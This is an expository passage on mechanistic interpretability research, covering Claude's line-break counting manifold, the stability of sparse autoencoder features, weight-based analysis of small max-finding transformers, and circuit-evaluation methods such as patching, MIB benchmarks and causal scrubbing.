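A direction can pass a demanding probe test and still be the wrong description of a feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. A line has to break when the next word would make it too long. The model's input is a series of tokens that carry no information about their length in characters, so it has to compute how full the line is. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the correct line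 breaks with high probability.

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the network doesn't represent it along a single direction. A probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and the analysis needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe succeeded because a curve can twist through several dimensions while its points stay roughly in order along one well-chosen line.

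The dictionary of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers, also contains ten features related to the count. Each responds to a range of counts, with one active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two or three features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give a position between them, so ten features are enough to reconstruct the whole curve quite closely.

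To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the six dimensions. This had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and shifted its activations by the difference between the average activations for 42 characters and those for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

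A curve has two advantages over a straight line here. It can keep 150 counts far enough apart while their activations stay about the same size, whereas on a line the largest count would need an enormous activation. A curve also helps the model compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number along a line, an attention head could in effect only multiply them, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking where the two are close. With curves, the head's weights can rotate one onto the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is almost full, and the head puts its attention on the previous line break.

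One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model has several of these heads, each with a different offset, and their summed output distinguishes the two cases. In later layers, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from averages predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

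The account also led to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads split their attention between it and the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The researchers did not work out how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width.

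Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Directions, curves or no unique set

The counting study bears on a dispute about what researchers are looking for. According to the linear view, a network's real features are directions, and each activation is a sum of a few of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if this is exactly true, and enough combinations of features occur, the set of directions is essentially unique. Suppose no input needs more than K features. Any other set of directions that describes every activation exactly will need at least K directions for some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer directions than the original set.

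They compare features to words. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so they may as well have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The theorem establishes what follows if real networks are built this way, but does not show that they are.

Other researchers think that many features are curved sets of points, or manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves and surfaces for days of the week, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to that for the next, the model's answers changed smoothly. A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve either with a small group of directions that are all active along its whole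 length or with features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two untidily, and they argue that researchers should look for groups of related features.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features are easier to discover, but they break the computation into many small interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve is clearly better for explaining line breaking, because one rotation replaces a long list of weights between count features and width features. Drawing the curve was easier because the quantity it represents was a known number, and nobody has an equally good way to draw one for a concept like "sarcasm".

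The most sceptical position is that there is no unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

The training loss gives some reason for this caution. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider a network with two features, A and B. A dictionary could have an entry for each, or it could have three entries: "A only", "B only" and "A and B together". If A and B each occur on 20% of inputs and coincide on 10%, the two-entry dictionary uses an average of 0.4 entries per input and the three-entry one uses 0.3. Both reproduce the activations perfectly, so a loss that rewards using few entries per input always favours the three-entry dictionary,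 even if A and B are unrelated. In the limit, it favours a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the dictionary that needs the fewest bits to describe the activations. This criterion penalises large dictionaries as well as large numbers of active features. On images of handwritten digits, it selected a dictionary whose features look like pen strokes. The features in sparser dictionaries were whole memorised digits, while those in less sparse dictionaries were small fragments of digits.

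### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Two sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct the same activations can learn different features, though they ought to agree if the network has a definite set of features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their initial weights. When each autoencoder had a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of them.

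Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance matches at this threshold are very unlikely, because GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, where the similarity of two random directions almost never exceeds 0.15. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never reappeared.

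The unstable features were active about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the copy and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space, as if each run had produced a different set of axes for the same region. This is roughly what Bhalla and colleagues would expect if the region contains curves, since many different sets of directions can cover a curve.

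The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's features are reproducible.

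Peng and colleagues make the best case that features are stable. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually none. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, as their theory had predicted.

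These percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. But they fit a pattern in which autoencoders find frequent features reliably and rare ones unreliably. Korznikov and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial activations. They made each activation by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, using some directions much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

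The rare features on which an explanation of rare failures may depend are therefore the least likely to be in the dictionary.

### Comparison with simple baselines

Stable features could still be no more useful than those from a simpler method. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping each dictionary direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well feature labels predict activity, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 at picking out known concepts with one feature, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, compared with 0.72.

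A similarity of 0.8 leaves some room for learning, so the restricted directions were not entirely random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one type captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Still, the results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence of real features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the most widely used set of tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures and that the others are noisier than the field assumes.

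Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting a given property of a text from a model's activations. They assembled 113 datasets, with properties ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they chose the best of several ordinary methods on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. Then they repeated the process with probes on autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also brought no overall gain when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer type of autoencoder on the same datasets and found only a marginal improvement over older ones.

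Results for steering a model's output are similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model replies in, where a difference of averages computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the autoencoder.

In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which property they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Gurnee and colleagues began the counting study without either. They first tried probes and activation patching alone and made little progress, because they did not know that the model represents line width separately from the character count, or that the width appears only at line breaks. The crosscoder's features led them to both facts. Even so, dozens of those features looked like vague detectors of wrapped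 text until the researchers measured them on text whose line widths they had set.

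## Tracing features to the output: a transformer that finds the largest number

A set of features explains a network's accuracy only if someone can trace them to the output. The 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers are small enough to trace. Each has one attention layer with a single head, no multi-layer perceptron, and 8,320 weights, and represents every number from 0 to 63 as a vector of 32 entries. Training used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible. The networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences on average, so they cannot simply have memorised the answers.

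The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network, then measured the same quantities in all 151. The figures below are averages over all 151 networks unless they concern that one network.

Gross gives an example of such a network's output in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the network correctly predicts 62, which has a logit of 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

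### Splitting the network into paths

The network gives its answer at the last position. Its 64 logits are

logits = A(xE + P)VOU + (x₄E + P₄)U

where A, the head's division of attention among the four positions, is

A = softmax((x₄E + P₄)QKᵀ(xE + P)ᵀ / √32)

Each capital letter other than A is a table of weights. E holds a vector for each number and P holds a vector for each position. x picks out the rows of E for the four input numbers, so xE + P is a list of four vectors, and x₄E + P₄ is the one at the last position. Q and K determine the attention scores, V and O determine what the head copies, and U turns a vector into logits. The superscript ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the four scores become shares that add up to 1.

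The formula has two terms because the head adds its output to the vector already at the last position. U then multiplies the sum, and (a + b)U = aU + bU. The second term is called the direct path because it bypasses the head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of splitting a transformer.

Multiplying the weights along each path gives tables whose rows and columns stand for numbers between 0 and 63:

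- The attention table S comes from E, Q, K and E again. S[q, k] is the score that the head gives to the number k when the last number is q, after the division by √32.
- The copying table C comes from E, V, O and U. C[k, j] is the amount that full attention to k adds to the logit of answer j.
- The direct table D comes from E and U. D[q, j] is the amount that a last number of q adds to the logit of j, whatever the head does.

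Positions need a little more bookkeeping. Gross and colleagues fold the average position vector into the vectors for the numbers and put the differences between positions into two small tables, one for attention and one for copying. The entries of the first average only 0.31 in size, and ablating it made no real difference to accuracy, as described earlier. The second is also negligible. Without these two tables, if the input numbers are t₁ to t₄ and their shares of attention are a₁ to a₄, then

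logit of j = a₁C[t₁, j] + a₂C[t₂, j] + a₃C[t₃, j] + a₄C[t₄, j] + D[t₄, j]

The five tables together have 12,800 entries, more than the number of weights they came from, but every entry has a meaning. For example, C[50, 49] is the amount a 50 contributes to the answer "49", whereas a single weight in V connects two unlabelled dimensions.

### Larger numbers get more attention

Gross and colleagues applied the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into separate channels, to find out what the attention table does. Before the division by √32, the strongest channel has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the strongest channel accounts for nearly everything in the table.

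On the side of the last number, this channel is almost flat. All 64 entries are close to 1/8, so the scores hardly depend on which number comes last. On the other side, the entries rise steadily from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues call this the "size direction", because an activation's extent along it shows how large the number is. The score for a number k is then about

7,800 × 1/8 × size(k) / √32

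where size(k) is the entry for k. On average the score rises by 1.236 when k increases by 1. Since softmax raises e to the power of the score, each extra unit multiplies a number's attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44. In the example above, 62 is 22 units larger than 40, so it gets hundreds of billions of times as much attention.

The other channels are weak but not zero. In *40*, an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross said he thinks replacing the attention table with its strongest channel slightly improves the network. In the network they examined most closely, Gross and colleagues measured what was left after removing the size direction and some weaker structure. The remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85 before the division by √32 and about 0.33 after it, which is roughly a quarter of the step between neighbouring numbers. How well this network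 focuses on large numbers also depends somewhat on the last number.

### The head copies what it attends to

A perfect copying table would have large entries on its diagonal, where the number attended to and the answer are the same, and smaller, equal entries everywhere else. In the trained networks, a diagonal entry is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row. For every number above about 6, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row.

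The logits for the wrong answers are lower by different amounts, though. In the example, nearly all the attention is on 62, so the logits are close to row 62 of the copying table. The logit for 61 is 15.8 below the logit for 62, and the logit for 63 is 32 below it. Some unevenness is unavoidable because the head passes information about 64 numbers through 32-dimensional vectors. A table built this way cannot have one value all along its diagonal and another single value everywhere else.

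Elhage and colleagues mostly used eigenvalues to look for copying in language models, where copying is harder to define. If a table has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model were mainly copying, which agreed with their inspection of the weights. But they warn that the test is not conclusive. For example, the table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit.

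The largest-number task allows a more direct test because the target property is accuracy. If all the attention is on the largest number and the direct path does not interfere, the network is right when that number's diagonal entry is the largest in its row.

### The direct path

The direct path receives only the last number, so by itself it could provide only a guess based on that number. The chance that none of the other three numbers is larger is 51% if the last number is 50, and 0.5% if it is 10.

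The direct table's entries have an average size of 2.54, compared with 21.7 in the copying table. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the direct table mainly favours larger answers, whatever the last number is, and slightly favours the last number itself. Both tendencies are reasonable for a guess, since large numbers are more often the maximum and the last number is the maximum about a quarter of the time.

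### A close call: one 50 and three 49s

The explanation is easiest to believe when one number is much larger than the rest. An input with one 50 and three 49s is a harder case. Gross and colleagues do not work through it, so the calculation below is not from their paper, though it uses their averages.

If each 49 gets 1 unit of attention, the 50 gets 3.44. The 50's share is 3.44 / 6.44, or 0.53, and the three 49s together get the remaining 0.47. Attention to the 50 raises the logit of 50 above the logit of 49 by 0.53 × 21.7, and attention to the 49s reduces that lead by 0.47 × 21.7. With unrounded shares, the logit of 50 ends up about 1.5 higher than the logit of 49.

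The network gets this input right only if the 50 receives more attention than the three 49s combined. The attention score must therefore rise by more than ln 3, or about 1.10, from 49 to 50. The average rise per unit is 1.236, not far above this minimum.

The table gives the same calculation for other inputs, assuming that the largest number appears once and that any numbers besides it and the runner-up are too small to matter.

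| Gap between largest number and runner-up | Runner-up appears once | Runner-up appears twice | Runner-up appears three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

### Where the network is likely to fail

A margin of 1.5 is small enough that details the explanation omits can matter. One is the direct path, whose entries are typically about 2.5, though only the difference between its entries for 49 and 50 matters here, and that may be much smaller. Still, the direct path slightly favors the last number, which suggests that the network is more likely to fail on 50, 49, 49, 49 than on 49, 49, 49, 50.

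The attention step also varies, averaging 1.22 per unit with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. The threshold of 1.10 is less than one standard deviation below this average, so for some pairs of neighbouring numbers the three smaller ones may well get more total attention than the largest.

Unevenness in the copying table could have the same effect. Suppose full attention to 50 put the answer 50 ahead of 49 by 18, while full attention to 49 put 49 ahead by 22. For the input with one 50 and three 49s, the margin in favor of 50 would then be 0.53 × 18 − 0.47 × 22, or about −0.8, so the network would answer 49.

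Gross and colleagues make a more pessimistic calculation for the same network. When it attends only to the largest number, the closest wrong answer is usually at least 7 logits behind. Full attention to some other number could typically favour a wrong answer by up to about 43 logits. If that number is one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, so this figure falls to about 13, which is still more than 7. If it is three below, the figure is only about 1.1. So the details of the copying table matter little unless the two largest numbers are close together.

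These cases are too rare to explain most of the average error rate. Only 252 of the 16.8 million sequences consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it. Another 2,401 contain only numbers up to 6, the range in which copying is unreliable. An average error rate of 0.08% corresponds to about 13,400 sequences, so most of the errors would remain unexplained even if a network got every sequence in both groups wrong. Error rates vary a great deal between networks, however, and a few poor networks probably raise the average. The next sequences to check are the 23,436 in which the largest number appears once and the number just below it appears twice. Their calculated margin is 5.7, which moderate unevenness in the copying table could cancel.

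### Longer lists

The same arithmetic suggests that the mechanism would work less well on longer lists. If the same attention scores applied to a list of one 50 and four 49s, the 50 would get 3.44 units of attention and the 49s would get 4 in total, so the network would answer 49. Gross and colleagues trained other networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and estimated average accuracies of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.5%. But each of those networks learned its own weights for one list length, and random lists seldom contain one largest number and many copies of the next largest.

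*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows the problem in a related network, which uses a single attention head to output a feature of the largest item in a set. The network's attention focused sharply on the right item only for set sizes seen in training. The paper also proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, each item's share of the attention must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows.

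*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that a published network with ordinary softmax attention finds the right item in only 22.6% of sets of 4,096 items. The paper replaces the softmax with a layer that compares items with one another and picks the one that no other item beats. The resulting network trained only on sets of 5 to 16 items, but its error rate never exceeded 0.05%, even on sets of 16,384. So an explanation that is accurate for four numbers can also correctly imply that a network will fail on inputs the target property does not cover.

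### The general method

The steps that worked for the largest-number networks apply to other transformers:

1. Write the network as a product of its layers.
2. Expand the product into a sum with one term for each path from input to output.
3. Multiply the weights along each path to get a table from input tokens to logits, or to attention scores.
4. Look for a simple pattern in each table, such as one strong channel or a large diagonal.
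5. Combine the patterns to work out what the network does on a given input.

Softmax is nonlinear, so the network's weights can't simply be multiplied through it. Elhage and colleagues get around this by imagining two runs of the network. The first records every head's shares of attention. The second holds those shares fixed, which makes the logits a weighted sum over the input tokens. They can then study separately how the heads arrived at the shares.

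Splitting a head in this way can reveal mistakes that look strange from the outside. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps a language model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The attention table determines how strongly the current word, "in" or "at", attends back to "keep". The copying table determines what "keep" adds to the logits, regardless of the current word. So if the head raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

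This analysis quickly becomes harder in larger networks. A one-layer network has a direct path and one path for each head. With 12 heads in each layer, a two-layer network has 169 paths, including those that pass through a head in both layers, and a ten-layer network has about 138 billion. Attention scores also split into paths after the first layer, because a later head computes its scores from vectors that earlier heads have changed.

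Multi-layer perceptrons are a more basic obstacle because the effects of different paths on a neuron's output can't be calculated separately and added. If one path contributes 5 to a neuron and another contributes −8, the total is −3, so the neuron outputs zero. Computing the neuron's output for each path separately would give 5 and 0, which add up to 5. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of the models they studied and say they had much less success understanding them.

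The tables also grow with the vocabulary, and a copying table for about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer language model to understanding a giant linear regression, where no part of the procedure is mysterious but nobody can hold it all in their head. The largest-number networks are easier to understand because a few numbers summarise their tables well. One way to look for similar summaries in other models is to search among singular directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) trains a set of switches that keep as few of these directions as possible in a model's attention and perceptron weights while preserving its behaviour on a task.

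### What the argument leaves unproved

Gross and colleagues measured every part of the mechanism, and the parts fit together. Still, their informal argument does not establish several things that the conclusion depends on:

- Attention has to rise by enough from each number to the next, whichever number comes last. That makes 63 steps for each of 64 last numbers, or 4,032 in all, and 1.236 is only their average.
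- The weak channels in the attention table must not favour the wrong number when the scores are close. Gross and colleagues describe them as noise, but they are not completely random. When the researchers replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random ones of similar sizes, the largest difference they produced between two scores was about 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real network. The leftovers are larger for large numbers, perhaps because the largest number in a sequence tends to be further ahead of the runner-up when it is high, so training has less reason to remove errors there.
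- The copying table has to favour the right answer over all 63 wrong ones by enough to survive imperfect attention. Researchers can read the entries off the table, but Gross and colleagues have no simpler account of how 32 dimensions manage to copy 64 numbers.
- The direct path, the effects of position and the leftover attention must not all push towards the same wrong answer on the same input. Each is small on average, which does not rule this out.

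The argument also gives no figure for accuracy. It makes a high score unsurprising, but someone who knew only the averages could not tell whether to expect 99% or 99.99%. To get numbers, Gross and colleagues used the explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, and Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimated the average probability that such a network assigns to the right answer.

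## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

Researchers explained the largest-number networks by reading their weights, which is rarely practical in larger models. But they can test an explanation of almost any network by changing some of its activations and checking whether the effect on the output matches the explanation. The result of the test depends on which activations they change, what values they substitute and how they score the effect.

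### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose an explanation names a circuit C inside a network N. Researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure the target property m, which might be the average logit difference. Mueller and colleagues then calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the result of ablating every part. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and a score of 1 means that it matches the whole network. Researchers usually call this ratio faithfulness. But it compares only outputs, so it is indirect evidence of faithfulness in the stricter sense, which concerns how the network computes them.

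The researchers who mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name sentences used two further standards. A complete circuit includes everything that does the job, even parts that duplicate one another. To check this, researchers remove the same parts, K, from both the circuit and the network. Whichever parts of the circuit they choose, the results should be about equal:

m(C without K) ≈ m(N without K)

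A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part v, there must be some K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

m(C without K) ≠ m(C without K and v)

In a made-up network, P and Q do the same job, and the logit difference rises by 4 if at least one of them is working. R adds 1 and S adds nothing, so the whole network's logit difference is 5.

| Circuit | Logit difference | f | Complete? | Minimal? |
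|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| P, R | 5 | 1 | No | Yes |
| P, Q, R | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| P, Q, R, S | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |

The circuit of P and R has a perfect score but is incomplete. Removing P lowers the circuit's result to 1, while the whole network's result stays at 5 because Q is still there. Removing Q alone changes nothing, but once P is gone, removing Q lowers the network's result from 5 to 1, so Q belongs in the third circuit.

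Checking every subset K is rarely possible, since a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Some published circuits also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that a circuit for completing Python documentation passed a minimality test, but two others approximated their models about as well with 20% of their connections removed.

### What to put in place of an activation

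Researchers can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Redwood Research argues for the last option because the claim under test is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task. Zeros and averages come closer to testing a different claim, that the network would work equally well without the component.

For example, a component might output 3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the rest, independently of the right answer, and a later layer might use the square of this output. The square is always 9, so replacing the output with its value on another input doesn't change the square. Replacing the output with its average, 0, gives the later layer a value it has never received, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

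Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a comparison prompt that researchers choose, and the change in m measures the component's effect. This needs a separate run for every component or connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a very small change in that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose m is a − 2, or zero if that is negative, and patching raises the activation a from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and patched activations. With five evenly spaced points (1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6), the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8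 × 4 = 3.2.

Both the exact and the approximate methods change one part at a time, so they can miss parts that duplicate each other. In the made-up network, patching only P or only Q has no effect, so a search that ranks parts by these effects would find only R.

### Benchmarks of circuit-finding methods

A large circuit can score well just by including most of the network. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, therefore scores each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots f against size. It uses two summaries of the curve:

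CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best.

The CPR and the CMD differ because f can exceed 1. Suppose the made-up network had a fifth part that lowered the logit difference by 1, so that the whole network scored 4. The circuit of P, Q and R would still score 5, and f would be 1.25. That raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the network.

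The table gives CMD scores for three tasks. The last column gives the AUC for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check which connections each method ranked highly. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Name sentences, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUC) |
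|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, comparison inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The kind of ablation greatly affects these results. MIB evaluates circuits using comparison inputs, which favours searches that also use them. On the name sentences, attribution patching looks about ten times better when it searches with comparison inputs than with averages. On the known circuit, averages did slightly better.

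Exact patching came close to a perfect CMD on GPT-2 Small but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than random choice did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many connections together.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report no clear winner, because the ranking depended on the metric. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the highest CPR on GPT-2 Small's name sentences, 2.43, with a CMD of 0.03. Another team discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others, and got a lower CPR, 1.89, but a better CMD, 0.02.

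The metrics disagree more sharply about Llama 3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions. Integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87 when it selected whole components and 1.05 when it selected connections, so selecting components looks much better. By CMD it looks much worse, at 0.33 compared with 0.14. (The two metrics must be using different circuits from the same method, since for any one series the CMD is at least as large as the gap between the CPR and 1.)

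Good results on one model may not carry over to another. A method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for the name sentences in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen 2.5.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching can show that a component matters, but an explanation should also specify what the component computes. In 2022, Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing to test such claims. Researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then check whether the network still performs well.

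Redwood illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and has to determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C and the third number are irrelevant.

On the input (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. They also work backwards from each component. If A depends only on the first number, the second and third numbers that feed into A can come from still other inputs. Researchers make all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the inputs at random, and repeat this many times.

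Redwood scores the result by how much of the network's performance survives. The measure is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer:

share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is what the network gets if its outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

One test used a three-layer transformer that classified random strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with 99.99% accuracy. Redwood's explanation is that two attention heads apply something like the counting rule and a third applies the nesting rule from right to left.

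| What the explanation specifies | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Which three heads inform the output, and what each one checks | 93% |
| The same, plus where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the first row, plus where the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so small errors have more chances to raise the loss. The percentages also make the results look better than they are. The original loss was almost zero and the random loss was 4.30, so recovering 72% meant a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. That program would recover 87% on Redwood's scale. The explanation still has some value, because the scrubbed network remained very confident when it was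 wrong, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Rescaling its confidence would probably have lowered the loss a lot.

The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A comes up again. In the usual account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in the second layer attends to a token whose mark matches the current token and raises that token's logit. Redwood tested this account on a two-layer attention-only transformer, and it recovered only 35% of the performance. After the researchers allowed information to flow along several additional paths, the revised account recovered 86%.

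One of the researchers later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such percentages. He could not tell whether they meant an explanation was mostly right but missing some details, or basically wrong. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the experiments, largely because of these results.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the network's behaviour. Causal abstraction, a related approach, also makes swaps that should change the answer in a particular way. Researchers write the explanation as a small program and match each of its variables to some of the network's features. In an interchange intervention, they set a variable to the value it would have on a second input, do the same to the matching features, and compare the program's output with the network's.

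Mueller and colleagues use the example of 17 + 25. Suppose the explanation is that a language model adds as people do on paper. This can be written as a program with a variable that is 1 when there is a ten to carry and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so if the program computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32. To test the explanation, the researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the values of the features thought to represent the carry with those from its run on 30 + 47. An answer of 32 supports the explanation, while 42 suggests that the features do not control the carry. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the program and the model give the same answer.

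Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

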